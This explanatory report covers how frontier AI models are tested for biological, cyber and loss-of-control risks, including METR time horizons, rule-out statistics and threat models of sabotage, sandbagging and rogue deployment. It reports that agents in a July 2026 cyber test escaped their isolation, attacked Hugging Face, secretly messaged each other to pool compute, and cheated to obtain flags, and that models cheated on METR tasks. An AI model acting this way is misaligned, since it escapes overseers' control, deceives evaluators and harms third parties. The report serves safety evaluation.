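The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant benefit, but with only nine successes it could not rule out a large one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

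Other measures gave some signs of help. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference was also not quite statistically significant. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing the results, but it uses far more of the data.

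| Trial | People | What the trial measured | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Expert ratings of written plans | Material only for radiological weapons |
| Hong and colleagues, main result | 153 novices | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |
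| Hong and colleagues, later analysis | The same 153 | Success at a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in both groups and how much AI would help.

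The only other laboratory trials were much smaller or shorter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never done laboratory work. The researchers assumed that an untrained person usually lacks skill rather than knowledge, and they found that such studies can take months to plan and run.

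### Why written tests and laboratory results disagree

Differences between the AI models can't explain much of the gap between the fourfold benefit on computer-based tasks and the uncertain benefit in the laboratory, because the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues both used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, so each question already contains the relevant details in the correct terms. A novice with a failed experiment has to notice what matters, describe it to the model and recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

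Text is also a poor way to teach some manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show sterile technique or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

It is less clear whether the participants simply used AI badly. Forty per cent of them never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and in the computer-based study the models did better alone than when people used them. But in the laboratory, people who used AI more were no better at growing cells. If poor use was the problem, participants would have needed to use AI better, not just more.

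Chance may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. The laboratory results are compatible with a benefit of up to about 2.6 times, which is close to the bottom of the range for computer tasks. The studies measured different things, so their figures need not match. The laboratory trial also doesn't show that AI gave no help. AI could have doubled the chance of completing one step without the trial detecting it, and an effect of that size could matter for a threshold.

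Most thresholds for known weapons depend on whether a novice can do the work, and a laboratory trial tests this more directly than any written test. A developer would still be wrong to treat the trial by Hong and colleagues as reassurance about a model released in late 2026. They warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since models, tools and people's skill with them all improve. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could not measure whether AI helps with those steps.

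People with some training may gain more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. This matters because both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern attackers with some training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by an organiser of the laboratory trial, calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, but warns that such trials will be substantially harder to design and run.

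### Cyber benchmarks and the problem of remembered answers

OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. In each, an attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to make software do something it shouldn't), combine several steps and keep the intrusion going.

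Benchmarks test the early steps. ExploitBench gives an agent 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent gets a description of each flaw and the fix for it, and has to build an exploit. It earns partial credit for progress and full credit for running arbitrary code. The score for each flaw combines what the agent achieved over five attempts, so it reflects what a model can do for an attacker who keeps trying.

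Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected the result was inflated because Astra's training data included information about old flaws, a problem known as contamination. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different one and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's system card shows the results only in a chart, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the score at 39%. Noze treats the gap between 100% and 39% as a measure of how much the age of the flaws matters. That may overstate the effect of memory, because OpenAI describes the new result as how often Astra ran arbitrary code and doesn't mention the partial credit included in the original score. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

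Still, scoring 39% on flaws that Astra could not have memorised is better evidence of danger than scoring 100% on flaws that it might have. While working on them, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have been recalling a known answer.

Other tests support the finding that Astra was a large advance over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
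|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how software functions without its source code, in up to four attempts (262 compiled files made from 19 privately developed programs) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software resembling those that OpenAI uses to contain its models | 1 | 10 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |

All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were previously unknown. The benchmark also covers a danger in OpenAI's threat model, that a model might break out of its own test environment. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend only on the software with these flaws, because it has further layers of protection around it.

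### Simulated networks

The AI Security Institute points out that even expert-level hacking challenges test skills in isolation, while real attacks need dozens of steps across many machines. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole attack.

An early range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a corporate network. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also finished a range that simulates an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

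Counting the steps a model completes in a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) shows where it gets stuck, which a pass-or-fail score would not. But the range's designers included a path that works, and a well-defended real network may have no such path.

The institute designed its hardest range, Zero Energy, to remove that limitation. The range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network had been through a security review and had no intentionally planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Experts spent five months building the range, with design help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

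On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. The institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

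Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out three conditions, of differing importance, that affect how to read this result.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could achieve with the public version.

A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, so the runs are weaker evidence about the first stage of an attack, getting in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the extra access was not enough by itself.

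The third condition, the absence of a security team, probably matters most, because a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out within those five hours. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that the model succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 100% in the two other skills it tested this way. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on evasion was 51%. GPT-6 Astra had therefore improved at breaking in but not much at avoiding detection, which Zero Energy did not test.

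These conditions limit what we can infer from the result about attacks on well-guarded companies, but many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night. The National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### Attacking real software

The most direct cyber test has a model attack software that people rely on, in an isolated laboratory. Results from this kind of test were OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, which includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

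OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Human experts usually guide AI models in such research, and their guidance would have made it impossible to tell how much the model had contributed.

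Astra's first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, it had found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so OpenAI had evidence only about a weakened target. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

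The second target was a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws in both products to their developers.

Outside testing gave a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but Astra solved none of the seven in the most difficult group. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

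That conclusion is in tension with OpenAI's report of successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Test conditions may explain some of the difference. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access, many copies of itself and more than a day to work. Irregular and OpenAI may also mean different things by "hardened". One of Irregular's successes was against a browser engine with the browser's sandbox switched off, and Irregular noted that a real attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

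One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the model lacked time or tools. So OpenAI's browser result is stronger evidence than Irregular's failures about whether Astra can ever break a hardened target. Irregular's results are more useful for estimating how often it would. Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, so these results give less support to the idea that it can break hardened targets across many systems.

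### How the evidence differs between the domains

A computer can check whether a cyberattack worked by checking whether the model's code ran on the target. If the model finds a new flaw, the software's developers can confirm it when they fix it. Evaluators can also repeat a test cheaply, as the AI Security Institute did with its 12 runs.

Automatic checks can't always tell whether a success should count, but evaluators can settle this by examining the attack. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not accurately determine which part of the code was at fault, and added an AI agent to examine each solution. ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit challenges, uses an AI judge to confirm that a model exploited the intended flaw rather than taking a shortcut.

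Nobody can check a biological result in the same way, because that would mean making the weapon. Evaluators have to infer the danger from substitutes, using harmless biology in place of dangerous biology, paid volunteers in place of attackers, and often a written plan in place of the work itself. Each substitute could make the model seem more or less dangerous than it is.

The difference affects how firmly developers state their conclusions. OpenAI says it believes that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and can cite working exploits. As a precaution, it treats Astra as High for biology. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons, but says it is hard to be fully confident that the model passes the threshold.

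Cyber tests can show that a model is able to break into a system, but causing a catastrophe takes more than that. A browser exploit isn't enough to black out a power grid for a week, and the damage from an attack also depends on the defenders, how quickly people install fixes, and what the attacker wants. Checking automatically whether an attack succeeded makes it much easier to establish what a model can do, but evaluators still have to estimate the harm.

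Evidence about biological risk also takes longer to gather than evidence about cyberattacks. Astra's attack on the official version of a browser took less than two days. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models it tested. The organiser writing for GovAI concluded that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and recommended running such trials separately from releases, ideally every six months, to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict anything. The organiser also advised developers to build their safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

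## Testing for automated AI research and loss of control

An AI system doesn't need a human attacker to speed up AI research or escape its developer's control, so evaluators of these threats test what a model can do by itself. They also have to test early, because a developer can use a model to build a stronger one, or lose control of it, before any customer uses it. METR has therefore tried to assess both the model it is testing and the models the company will have several months later.

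METR's August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 is a good example to follow from start to finish. METR explained its reasoning more fully that November, when it repeated most of the assessment for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### The threat models behind the GPT-5 assessment

METR considered three threats:

| Threat | What would happen | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or sets off very rapid progress in some other way | The ability to do nearly all engineering work with minimal oversight |
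| Rogue replication | AI acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of people, and evades shutdown | Reliability in complex operations while fraud investigators and police try to stop it |
| Sabotage | AI undermines the work of its developer, for example by corrupting tests of itself | The ability to mislead its overseers without leaving evidence, and access to work that matters |

METR treats research automation and rogue replication as precursors to an AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower humanity. If a model is far from being able to do either, METR considers a takeover unlikely, though it accepts that other routes may exist.

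The tenfold figure is a demanding standard because people have to check what an AI writes. METR estimates that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time engineers would have needed to write it themselves, at least in some areas. If review took, hypothetically, 15% of that time, engineers could work at most about 6.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15), even if the AI wrote the code instantly. To work ten times as fast, they would have to stop reviewing most of the code in detail.

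METR covered sabotage in its GPT-5 evaluation but left most of it out of the follow-up. METR had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Nobody can directly test whether a model would make a whole company's research ten times as fast. METR instead measures a model's 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

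METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours would give two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.

An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time:

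chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success forms an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. It is one half when t equals H, for any value of k.

The table uses GPT-5's actual time horizon and an invented slope of k = 1, which means the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length.

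| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 34 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% time horizon in this example is 34 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's actual 80% estimate for GPT-5 was 26 minutes, which implies a slightly gentler slope of about 0.83. An agent working unsupervised needs to be much more reliable than 80%, but METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% time horizon accurately.

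The curve describes an average, and individual tasks vary a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically. The people METR times are new to the tasks, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who already knows the project.

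Human completion times are another source of error, because METR averages only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failures would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has a time horizon of two hours or four.

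Even the trend is harder to interpret than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

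### What OpenAI had to vouch for

GPT-5's time horizon would mean little if the model had deliberately underperformed, or if OpenAI had private tools that made it far more capable. METR therefore gave OpenAI a new "assurance checklist". *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

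METR published a summary of the assurances it received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which shows what such a checklist covers:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The abilities METR measured fitted the trend OpenAI expected from its growing use of computing power in training.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically.
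- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them, so its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI being honest and knowing its own systems well enough to answer correctly.

### From a two-hour time horizon to a low-risk conclusion

METR asked whether "incremental development" of GPT-5 could produce a model capable of automating AI research or of rogue replication. It defined the term as an improvement no larger than the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in architecture or in the tools and access that mattered for risk. It concluded that such a model was very unlikely to pose either threat.

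METR later acknowledged that this definition made the conclusion somewhat circular. If OpenAI's next model had been a bigger improvement over GPT-5 than GPT-5 was over o3, the prediction would not have applied to it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI could build within six months.

METR estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. This fitted the existing trend, so METR used the trend to make a deliberately pessimistic forecast:

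1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models, along with plausible time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using similarly capable models internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, so it used that as its upper bound.

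METR then had to argue that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still not be dangerous enough. Such a model would fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game just by playing with it. Its 80% time horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert AI for a new board game. METR considered this too unreliable for the model to do engineering with almost no supervision or to survive while being pursued.

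METR also expected low risk because of how AI performed on real work. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In METR's randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. When METR gave an agent a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

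METR also checked whether faults in its tests could have made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look less capable than it was. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted the runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR did not consider even this figure close to dangerous.

The argument was sound for late 2025, and METR acknowledged its main weakness, that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. The second assumption, that models do worse in real work than on tests, was also based on the models of that period. Evaluators need to check both assumptions again before applying the argument to newer models.

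### How models outgrew the tasks

METR's tasks were already too short to test its forecast properly. To find out how high a score the tasks could support, METR imagined a composite agent with the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent had a time horizon of only about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours with the faulty tasks excluded. These figures probably overstate what any one agent could achieve, because the composite combined the luckiest results.

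In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February. That range extends well below and well above METR's 20-hour bound. It is so wide because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks, even in the larger set, to show where its success rate drops to 50%. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

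METR therefore built longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used these tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) to estimate time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November. They found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

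The new tasks differ from the old ones, so 27 hours is only roughly comparable with the earlier 20-hour bound. METR had argued that OpenAI's models were safe partly because they would stay below that bound, though it never claimed that a model becomes dangerous at 20 hours. An evaluator can no longer make the same argument about the best public models.

The November tests also covered work that a computer can't easily score. Research involves this kind of work because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and may not find out for months whether they chose well. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

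These results are some of the best evidence that models could not yet replace whole research teams. But they cover only a few kinds of judgement, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Even a model with poor judgement could greatly speed up research if people chose the questions and left the rest to it.

### What developers measure besides tasks

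Once models can do most of the available tasks, developers need other evidence of how much AI is speeding up their research. They could measure how much their engineers produce. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

Writing eight times as much code does not mean research was eight times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argued that work other than coding can limit the gain. Suppose engineers spent half their time writing code and half deciding what to write. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could complete at most twice as many projects. If they produced eight times as much code, each project would have to use at least four times as much as before, perhaps because trying extra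 ideas took less effort.

Capability indices measure progress in the models themselves. Anthropic's progress is often measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), named after the research group Epoch AI. An index of this kind combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In this simplified version, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. With invented scores, the calculation works like this:

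| Model | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 4) | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 50% | 4 |

Model B has scores on both benchmarks, which link them and make it possible to compare A and C. Developers can keep extending the index this way as older benchmarks become too easy, as long as someone keeps making harder ones.

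Unlike hours of human work, the units of an index have no meaning outside it. If models used to gain one unit a month and now gain two, the rate of progress has doubled only if a unit represents as much improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. An index also can't be used to tell why progress sped up, which Anthropic has to know to apply its threshold.

The uncertainty is large enough to affect whether a company appears to have crossed such a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's models had gained on the ECI about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate came from METR's review of Anthropic, in which METR put the overall acceleration in capabilities at between 1.3 and 3 times and judged that AI probably caused most of it. That range extends from well below to well above the doubling in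 Anthropic's threshold.

The other criterion in Anthropic's threshold is how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers. To do so, a model would need both excellent programming skills and "research taste", the judgement to choose promising ideas. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, points out that a model able to replace these researchers could probably replace people in many other jobs.

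A company can't remove all its researchers for a few months to test whether a model can do their work, so it has to rely on less direct evidence. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR noted. In August, it judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its clearest tests had stopped registering improvements. It concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident than before.

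Even a reliable finding that a model can't replace researchers would not show how much it speeds them up, so a developer needs evidence on both questions.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

The risk of losing control of a model depends on its abilities, but also on the access a company gives its AI agents and how well it monitors them and protects its systems. The public may also never have seen the most capable agents. In late 2025, METR (2025) announced plans to regularly assess each company as a whole.

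The first such exercise led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests, public research and the findings of a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry.

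METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Unlike in the rogue replication that METR considered for GPT-5, these agents could start with access the company had already given them, so they would not first have to establish themselves in the outside world.

The assessment borrowed its structure from criminal investigations:

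- **Means:** What harmful actions could the agents take?
- **Motive:** Might they attempt those actions?
- **Opportunity:** Could an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards?

Means, motive and opportunity each require different evidence. Capability tests mostly concern means. Evaluators need to know how models behave and reason to judge motive, and how the company uses and monitors them to judge opportunity. Strong enough evidence that a model lacks any one of the three can support a low-risk conclusion, since the model would need all three to succeed.

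METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

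This conclusion is more worrying than METR's conclusion about GPT-5, but it concerns a different threat. Starting a small rogue deployment inside a company is much easier than evading shutdown in the outside world. METR also wrote only that the agents "plausibly" had what they needed to start such a deployment, which is not evidence that any of them had done so.

The pilot's design limits how much outsiders can learn from it. A company could withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell whether the risk was similar at all four or much higher at one.

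Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own models, in different terms, in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its claim about covert capabilities, discussed earlier, concerns means. On motive, it claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. On opportunity, it claims that its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

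Anthropic is less confident about its safeguards against the most dangerous case, a model whose severe misalignment is unknown and pervasive. It says they are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm in that case. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

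## Running tests so that the result supports a conclusion

One success in a fair test shows that a model has an ability, even after 50 failures. A failure may only reflect poor tools, too little time or a task that nobody could complete. Yet evaluators must rely on failures to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is called a rule-out. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

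### What a rule-out assumes

Evaluators need several premises to conclude from a model's failure on their tests that it can't do the task. They can check each premise at least partly.

| Premise | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A model able to cause the harm would pass the test | Compare the test with the hardest step in the threat model, and ask specialists whether an attacker could get around that step |
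| The evaluators saw the model's best performance | Remove refusals, improve the tools, and see whether a bigger budget still raises the score |
| The model was trying | Read its reasoning, and ask the developer whether training could have taught it to hide abilities |
| Every task was possible | Solve each task by the intended route |
| The evaluators made enough attempts | Calculate the highest success rate that the failures leave open |
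| The conclusion will hold until the next test | Forecast progress and keep a margin |

More testing can't fix a flaw in the first premise. If a model could design a new pathogen without being good at the narrow prediction tasks that OpenAI gave Astra, a thousand more failures on those tasks would add no evidence that it couldn't design one.

Memorised answers and cheating usually make a model look more capable than it is, so they mainly undermine findings that a model is dangerous. A failure is more reassuring if the model had the answers available. But cheating can still stop evaluators from ruling out a dangerous capability if they can't tell which successes to count.

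### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will fail all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, evaluators can exclude any success rate that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't exclude is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts this gives about 0.14, so a model that failed all 20 could still have a true success rate of about one in seven.

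| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

METR's usual six attempts per task work well for an average over 228 tasks, but six failures at one task are very weak evidence about whether the model can do that task.

An attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An evaluator who made 20 attempts would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

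The success rate that evaluators need to rule out depends on the threat model. Someone attacking software can run a model hundreds of times and see immediately whether each attempt worked. In a laboratory, each failed attempt can waste weeks of work, so a 1% success rate is much less useful.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a faulty tool causes every failure, evaluators learn no more from 300 attempts than from one. If a model fails because it lacks necessary knowledge, an attacker won't get a 63% chance of success just by trying repeatedly.

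### Elicitation and small budgets

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, through better prompts and tools, further training, or more time and attempts. Evaluators usually start by removing obstacles. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own program for running coding agents.

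Even a willing model with good tools may fail because it runs out of computing power. OpenAI saw an unplanned demonstration of this in July 2026, when agents taking its ExploitGym cyber test got around their isolation and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. An evaluator could reasonably have taken those 198 tasks as the limit of what the agents could do.

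Some agents ran with extremely high reasoning effort and kept looking for other ways to pass. They also found a way to exchange messages, which let them pool the computing power of runs that OpenAI had intended to keep separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

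This is good evidence that testing one agent at a time on a modest budget can miss what many agents with a large one can do, although it was not a controlled study of budgets and the agents mostly used the extra effort to cheat. If a threat model includes an attacker with a lot of computing power, evaluators need to give the tested model a comparable amount, as OpenAI did when it let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself against real software.

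### Leaked answers and cheating

Contamination probably explains part of the gap between Astra's scores on old and new browser flaws. Models with internet access can also look up answers during the test. In the July incident, some agents read the ExploitGym paper and its public code. Most of the agents already had the correct "flag", the secret string that proves an attack worked, because the code made it easy to work out. OpenAI's internal grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so scores alone would not have exposed the cheating. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using unpublished tasks and blocking internet access.

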